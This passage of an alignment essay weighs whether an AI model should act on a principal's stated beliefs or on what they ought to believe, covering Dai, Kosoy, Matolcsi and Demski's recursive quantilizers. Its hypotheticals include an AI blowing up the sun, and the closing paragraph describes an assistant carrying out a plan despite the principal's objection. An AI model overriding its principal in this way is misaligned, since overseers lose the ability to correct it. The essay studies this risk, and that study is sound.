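| keep the figure for success and lower the other | 0.6 | −2 |
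| make the smallest total squared change to both figures | 0.7 | +1 |
| the same, but give the figure for success three times the weight | 0.65 | −0.5 |
| keep the figure for success with support and raise the other | 0.8 | +4 |
| read 0.8 as the chance of success *if* the manager supports the plan | 0.6 | −2 |

The rules of probability show that the principal has made a mistake, but they don't determine which of these repairs to make. If the first four change the figures no more than necessary, the two probabilities end up equal. That would mean the plan never succeeds without the manager, which the principal never said.

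The last repair seems the most sensible. The two answers are consistent if, for example, the manager has a 0.5 chance of supporting the plan, and the plan has a 0.4 chance without that support. But an assistant can prefer this repair only if it already has some idea of how people talk and what they find plausible.

It is also debatable whether the principal should have to obey these rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise expected utility theory both as a description of how people choose and as a standard for how people and AI systems ought to choose. If they are right, the nearest coherent prior may not be the one a person ought to have.

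Obeying the rules of probability isn't enough either. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi imagines someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. That person can be coherent. Matolcsi finds it natural to think of probabilities as subjective, but still believes this one is wrong in some important sense, unlike a preference for vanilla over chocolate.

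### What a probability measures

Wei Dai suspected that his own P_H might contain nothing worth keeping. He thought the choice between P_A and P_H depended mostly on what probabilities are, and was puzzled that Demski had discussed lesser considerations but not this one. If probabilities measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, the assistant should use its greater intelligence to work out the correct prior. If they measure how much a person cares about each world, perhaps the assistant should learn that person's prior.

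Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* set out the options in 2009. A possible world here is a complete history of how things might have gone.

| What the probability of a world might measure | Dai's difficulty with it |
|---|---|
| how likely it is to be the one real world | nobody knows anything about the process that made one world real |
| how likely a person is to be in it, if all worlds are real | before any observations, no world seems likelier than another, but the weights can't all be equal |
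| how real it is | nobody knows what makes some worlds more real than others |
| how much a person cares about it, if all worlds are real | the weights are arbitrary, though people may be entitled to arbitrary values |

All four are arbitrary. A prior held before any evidence should represent total ignorance, but any prior one can write down contains some information. The universal prior, for instance, depends on the programming language used to measure program length. One could answer that evolution has given people a useful prior, but Dai replies that it could have done so only by working like a Bayesian learner, which would have needed a prior of its own.

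Dai leaned towards the fourth option because it tolerates arbitrariness best. It also leaves ordinary decisions unchanged, because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* also takes this view and describes a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as one whose heads futures matter nine times as much as its tails futures. A bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 5 on tails is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 under either description. Some philosophers of physics make a similar proposal about quantum mechanics. If every outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the world, an outcome's probability could be how much one should care about the branch where it happens.

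Matolcsi gives a case in which values clearly affect the probability. Researchers put someone to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. One could define her probability of heads as the p at which she is indifferent between the two. If eating two chocolates and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, that p is 1/3. If eating two is no better than eating one, p is about 0.38.

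A commenter on Dai's essay thought the fourth option led to absurdity, because if there is no fact about which world is real, people might as well care only about worlds where everything goes well. Dai answered that people don't do this for the same reason that they don't change their utility function to make everything infinitely good. They already care about other worlds and want to improve them. He asked whether the commenter would start buying lottery tickets after seeing a watertight proof that all possible worlds exist.

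On this view, people can also be wrong. Their starting weights are up to them, but they can make mistakes in working out what follows from those weights and the evidence. Dai describes wishful thinking as a miscalculation of this kind, which happens because the brain rewards people for expecting good things.

Dai's essay also mentions that treating priors as values has a drawback, because it adds another hard problem to the ones people already have about what to value. Matolcsi accepts this in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. He considers how much he cares about different worlds to be part of his moral outlook, which he is confused about and expects to change. An assistant serving someone like that shouldn't just copy the weights they give those worlds today, even if probabilities are nothing but weights. People can be mistaken about the right prior whether priors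 are objective or express what people care about, so the choice Dai posed in 2018 doesn't decide between the descriptive and the normative prior.

### Whether evidence leaves any choice

In a related debate, epistemologists disagree about whether a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief in any claim. Defenders of *uniqueness* hold that it does, while *permissivists* hold that several may be equally reasonable. If uniqueness is true, everyone with the same evidence should have the same beliefs, and an assistant that reasons better than its principal has a good chance of reaching those beliefs before the principal does.

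The philosopher Roger White defended uniqueness by imagining a pill that gives whoever takes it one of two opinions at random. If the evidence allowed both opinions, taking the pill would seem as good as studying the evidence. Permissivists can reply that people judge by their own standards of evidence, and by those standards the opinion they would reach through study looks more accurate than one picked by the pill. On this view, an assistant has a reason to use its principal's standards, but somebody with different standards could reasonably disagree.

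Uniqueness doesn't specify which prior is the right one. The oldest suggestion is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, but the answer then depends on how we describe them. Suppose a plan succeeds if a 100-kilometre delivery takes less than 1.6 hours, and we know only that it will take between one and two. If all times in that range are equally likely, the chance of success is 0.6. But the same range corresponds to average speeds between 50 and 100 kilometres per hour, and the plan succeeds if the average is above 62.5. If all these speeds are equally likely, the chance is 0.75. With the usual stakes, the plan is worth −2 by the first calculation and +2.5 by the second.

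The universal prior has the same difficulty, as Matolcsi explains. In a suitably contrived programming language, "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a short program. The choice of language stops mattering with unlimited evidence, but someone deciding whether to open the door doesn't have that. The universal prior also gives no probability to a world that no program can compute. Matolcsi asks, following Dai, what we should think if friendly, trustworthy aliens told us they had a device that could solve problems no computer can. Being certain that they are wrong seems overconfident.

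A moderate permissivist could say that the evidence rules out the 50% chance of Bigfoot but leaves room for disagreement about the delivery. An assistant could then correct its principal's beliefs only when they fall outside the reasonable range. Suppose any probability from 0.3 to 0.8 is reasonable for the disputed plan, given the records both have read. Then the principal's 0.2 and the assistant's 0.9 are both mistakes. Moving the principal's figure to 0.3 raises the plan's value only from −14 to −11, so the assistant still shouldn't go ahead.

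### Blowing up the sun

In 2015, Dai and Vanessa Kosoy discussed whether an AI needs the right prior. Kosoy thought there was no single correct prior and suggested a "pure learning" phase, in which an operator overrides the AI's choices and makes it try many different actions.

They were discussing an AI that wrongly suspects that any departure from its routine will land it in Hell. Suppose it gives this a 5% chance and values Hell at −1,000, while trying something new would otherwise gain it 10. It expects trying something new to be worth 9.5 − 50 = −40.5, so it never does and never finds out that it was wrong. An operator can correct this belief by forcing it to try something new once. Kosoy expected all universal priors to reach the same result after a long enough phase, although an absurd prior would take extremely long.

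Dai replied with an example of a prior that no such phase could correct. Suppose the AI gives a large weight to a world exactly like ours, except that lots of good things happen if the sun gets blown up. Everything the AI sees in training is equally likely in that world and in ours, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and training doesn't change the odds. The AI could find out for certain which world it is in only by blowing up the sun. The weight needn't be large if the good things are good enough. If the AI gives that world a one-in-a-million chance, and values the good things there at a billion and the loss in our world at 100, blowing up the sun has an expected value of about 1,000 − 100 = 900.

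Dai suggested that even if no prior is correct for everyone, there might be "the right prior for me", which an AI could somehow extract. Forcing an AI to explore would be unnecessary if its prior were good, since it would explore sensibly anyway, and wouldn't be enough if its prior were bad. It would help if the prior were only somewhat bad and reliably became good after enough exploration, but as far as Dai knew, nobody had proposed such a prior.

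Kosoy found the idea of a personal prior more appealing, but noted that one can change the prior and the utility function together without affecting any decision. Kosoy thought the AI would still need a learning phase, because even with an exact formula for the right prior, it couldn't immediately work out everything the formula implied, and so would at first act on something other than that prior.

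That is a good reason to let an AI learn before it acts, but it doesn't resolve the example of the sun. Most people reject that world without having seen evidence against it, and few would want to change their minds. So Dai's later worry that P_H might contain nothing worth keeping seems too pessimistic.

### What people would believe if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should aim for people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. One could define the normative prior similarly.

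Extrapolating a prior takes an extra step, because learning a fact changes what a person believes now but doesn't necessarily change what they should have believed at the start. Someone who sees a positive test result should raise their probability for the plan, but their earlier probability of 0.2 may have been reasonable. The extra step is to ask the better-informed person what they should have believed before seeing the evidence. An agent with open-minded updatelessness revises its prior in the same way.

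Matolcsi hopes to settle his own prior during a "Long Reflection", once the world is safer. He expects it to involve more philosophy, conversations with trusted AI advisers, and perhaps raising children or enhancing his intelligence. He also imagines trading with people whose intuitions are strong where his are weak. Until then, he tries to keep his options open and guess what he will conclude.

His present, eccentric guess is that only about 0.1% of his concern goes to worlds in proportion to how simple their laws are. The rest goes to other kinds of world, such as the most dramatic or the most beautiful. But the world around him looks simple, so he can affect the dramatic worlds only if some odd story is true, for example that a deity in one of them created this world to raise successors. He gives such stories about 0.025%, compared with the 0.1% that rests directly on the world he sees,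 so they make up a fifth of the total. After further discounts, he lowers that share to about 1%. He concludes that he should act almost as if only simple worlds mattered, although perhaps he should call his grandparents a bit more often.

Matolcsi admits that he made up the numbers, but they illustrate how two very different priors can lead to nearly the same behaviour once both are updated on the evidence. The sun is an exception because one untestable hypothesis has enormous stakes. Matolcsi avoids this problem by capping how much value each kind of world can contribute, so no hypothesis could be worth a billion to him.

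Reflection might change what a person cares about, so we also need to explain why they should want to reflect. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use the framework of Jeffrey and Bolker to prove that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under quite general conditions. In their illustration, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and each thinks that sharing it and fighting over it are equally good. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so "sharing" includes a good division and a bad one. If sharing was worth 0 because these two divisions are equally likely and worth +4 and −4, anyone who can tell them apart can choose the one worth +4.

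The theorem assumes that people don't expect reflection to move their views in any particular direction. A principal who expects that reflection would raise their probability for the plan from 0.2 to 0.5 should raise it now. If they expect it to rise only because a persuasive adviser will do most of the talking, they have reason not to reflect with that adviser.

London and Mohseni's agents also start from commitments they already endorse and make them more precise. Their result therefore gives a principal a reason to want their own prior refined, but not to want it replaced by one that starts from different commitments. Dai said he might happily change his prior in any number of ways, so he may want more than refinement.

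### Learning without a final standard

Demski returned to the problem in *Learning Normativity* (2020), which describes how a system might learn what people ought to do and think when people are unreliable guides to this. Demski thought that learning the human prior, as Christiano had proposed, would get a system 99% of the way but would fall short because people don't fully endorse their own reactions. Demski left open whether 99% would be enough for safety.

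Children do something similar when they learn a language. The adults around them make mistakes and can't state all the rules of grammar, and the rules they do state have exceptions. Yet nearly all children learn to speak correctly, and some end up speaking better than their teachers. Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal in 2021, objected that there is no single correct way to use a language, since journalists and novelists follow different norms. If norms for belief also vary in this way, a person may have more than one normative prior.

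Demski's system would not treat any feedback as final. When a teacher calls an answer wrong, the system might multiply its odds that the answer is wrong by three, so later evidence can outweigh the teacher. It should also be able to reinterpret what people tell it. It might learn that someone's judgments get worse right before lunch, or that "weird" can mean either "unusual" or "bad". In the earlier example, the system might work out what the principal meant by 0.8.

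No loss function would be final either. A loss function measures how badly a system is doing, and developers train the system to reduce it. Nobody can write one that captures everything people value, so developers might have the system learn people's values instead. But they would then need a loss function for that learning, and if the system learned that function too, they would need another. Demski wanted the system to accept feedback at every level at once and apply what it learned at one level to the rest. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly every level.

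Finally, people should be able to criticise how the system thinks as well as what it concludes. Ordinary Bayesian learning handles this badly. Suppose a system assigns 3% probability to the hypothesis that blowing up the sun would do great good, 1% to a similar hypothesis about Jupiter, and 96% to everything else. If a person rules out the first hypothesis, the remaining probabilities must add up to 1, so the Jupiter hypothesis rises from 1% to about 1.03%. The person would want it to fall, since the same objection applies to it.

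A developer could add a second set of hypotheses to learn which of the first are bad. But *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2021) points out that the second set may be just as bad, and nobody would be checking it. Demski therefore wanted hypotheses that evaluate each other and themselves. The system's confidence in a hypothesis could then depend on its existing confidence in that same hypothesis, and Demski thought it quite unclear how such a system should update.

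### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's first attempt at such a system used quantilizers. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people consider safe, such as what a sensible person might do, and picks at random from the few per cent with the highest scores. It doesn't simply take the top-scoring action, because the score may be wrong. If one in 10,000 actions in the distribution would be catastrophic, and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, the risk of catastrophe is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 1%. This limit holds even if the score is badly wrong.

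Someone still has to provide the score and the safe distribution. Demski's idea was to produce these with quantilizers too. In the revised version, *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020), the quantilizer chooses among question-answering systems. One can ask each system an ordinary question, but also how to score such systems, or which distribution of them would be safe to choose from. In its ideal form, the procedure works like this:

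1. People provide a first safe distribution of systems and a first way to score them. The scores reflect their own answers to many questions, and their verdicts on whether particular systems reason well.
2. A quantilizer uses these to produce a new distribution of systems.
3. Two systems drawn from the new distribution provide the next round's score and safe distribution, and the quantilizer runs again.
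4. The rounds continue until another one would change nothing. A system drawn from the final distribution then answers people's questions.

Feedback is taken literally in the first round, but systems in later rounds can interpret it. Suppose a principal gives a probability of 0.8 for a plan succeeding with the manager's support. The first round favours systems that agree. But if people have also explained other mistakes of this kind, later systems may work out that the principal meant 0.8 *if* the manager supports the plan. People can still correct the whole process by adding feedback and running it again from the beginning.

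Demski soon doubted that quantilizers were the right tool, because each round can add risk. If every round had a 1% risk of catastrophe, ten rounds would have a risk of nearly 10%, and the limit would become useless as the rounds continued. If each round made the next half as risky, the total would never exceed 2%, but Demski didn't know how to show that the risk would fall fast enough.

The other problem is that the process could end at the wrong values. Many systems may have values that are perfectly consistent but different from people's, and such systems would choose successors like themselves. Suppose one system in a million fits people's feedback well and has the right values, and ten in a million have consistent but disastrous ones. To find the good system, the quantilizer has to pick from the top millionth. The upper limit on the risk is then 0.00001/0.000001 = 10, which is useless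 because a probability can't exceed 1.

One suggested fix is to start with a well-behaved system and use quantilizers only to make small improvements to it. Disastrous changes then need to be rare only among small changes, but developers must already have a well-behaved system.

### A circle in the argument

All these routes to a normative prior face the same objection:

1. A principal's judgments contain errors, and an assistant needs a standard of good judgment to tell the errors from the beliefs.
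2. The principal has to endorse the standard, and the assistant's evidence of what they endorse comes from their judgments.
3. Those judgments may be wrong too, so the assistant needs a standard for correcting them.
4. Letting the principal think for longer doesn't help, because where they end up depends on where they start and on which changes count as improvements.

So nobody can derive the normative prior from the descriptive one without assuming part of the normative one. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem about inferring goals is related to this conclusion.

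A simple model shows how the starting point can matter. Suppose a person relies partly on scientific method and partly on tradition, and each standard scores 0.9 when judged by itself and 0.1 when judged by the other. At each step, the person averages each standard's scores, weighted by their trust in the standard doing the judging. They then multiply their trust in each standard by its average score and rescale so that trust totals 100%. Someone who starts with 60% of their trust in science has 67% there after one step and 79% after two, and ends up trusting only science. Someone who starts at 40% ends up trusting only tradition, and both people become perfectly consistent.

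One reply is that, in the model, anyone who starts above 50% ends up in the same place, so an assistant could misjudge the starting point slightly without doing any harm. A commenter on *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* argued similarly that probably few theories hold up by their own standards, so most small differences between starting points should disappear. Some standards also undermine themselves. For example, if tradition held that people should trust science more than tradition, everyone with any trust in science would end up relying on science. But a bad enough start still leads to a bad end, and nobody knows how far off the start can safely be. Jérémy and the other reviewers of *Learning Normativity* also noted that nothing guarantees that all self-examining processes will reach the same conclusions.

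One can also reply that the objection would apply equally to children learning a language, who nevertheless learn it. But children start with human brains that already favour some interpretations over others. Demski similarly concedes that ideal learners have no difficulty with unreliable teachers as long as they have the right prior.

In response, John Wentworth proposed building in the assumption that people are trying to communicate. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to several words. "Blue" could mean "sky" and "sapphire" or "sky" and "water", but someone who meant "sky" and "water" would probably have said "weather". An AI could reason this way about everything its developers tell it, and even about its own source code, which they chose for a reason. Demski worried that the AI might never improve on the model of communication it started with. Wentworth largely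 agreed that the approach depends on this improvement, and said there was essentially no theory to show that it would happen.

*New year, new research agenda post* suggests considering people's preferences about how an AI should model them. A principal might, for instance, want the assistant to disregard beliefs they hold only when frightened. This brings in the principal's own standards early, but the assistant still has to understand the principal well enough to learn those preferences.

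Perhaps the dependence on a starting point is harmless as long as the principal chose it. If priors express what people care about, a normative prior has nothing else to depend on, and London and Mohseni's theorem gives the principal a reason to welcome the result. But two careful people might then reflect forever and still disagree, with neither of them mistaken. Anyone who accepts uniqueness will find that unacceptable, and so will many people who reject uniqueness if one of the two is the man who expects to find Bigfoot.

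An assistant can often avoid the problem by leaving options open while its principal thinks, as Matolcsi tries to do for himself. But it can't do this with the disputed plan, which it can only carry out now. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the principal, after long reflection, would give the plan a 0.9 chance of success, and a 30% chance that they would stay at 0.2. The plan's expected value is then 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 14 = +0.7, so an assistant that acts on the normative prior carries it out.

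An assistant that acts on what the principal ought to believe may not stop when the principal objects. Like a value learner, it may have expected the objection and counted it among the principal's mistakes. The principal can guard against this by telling the assistant to use their present beliefs until they have reflected on them, but then the assistant will also act on the mistakes in those beliefs.
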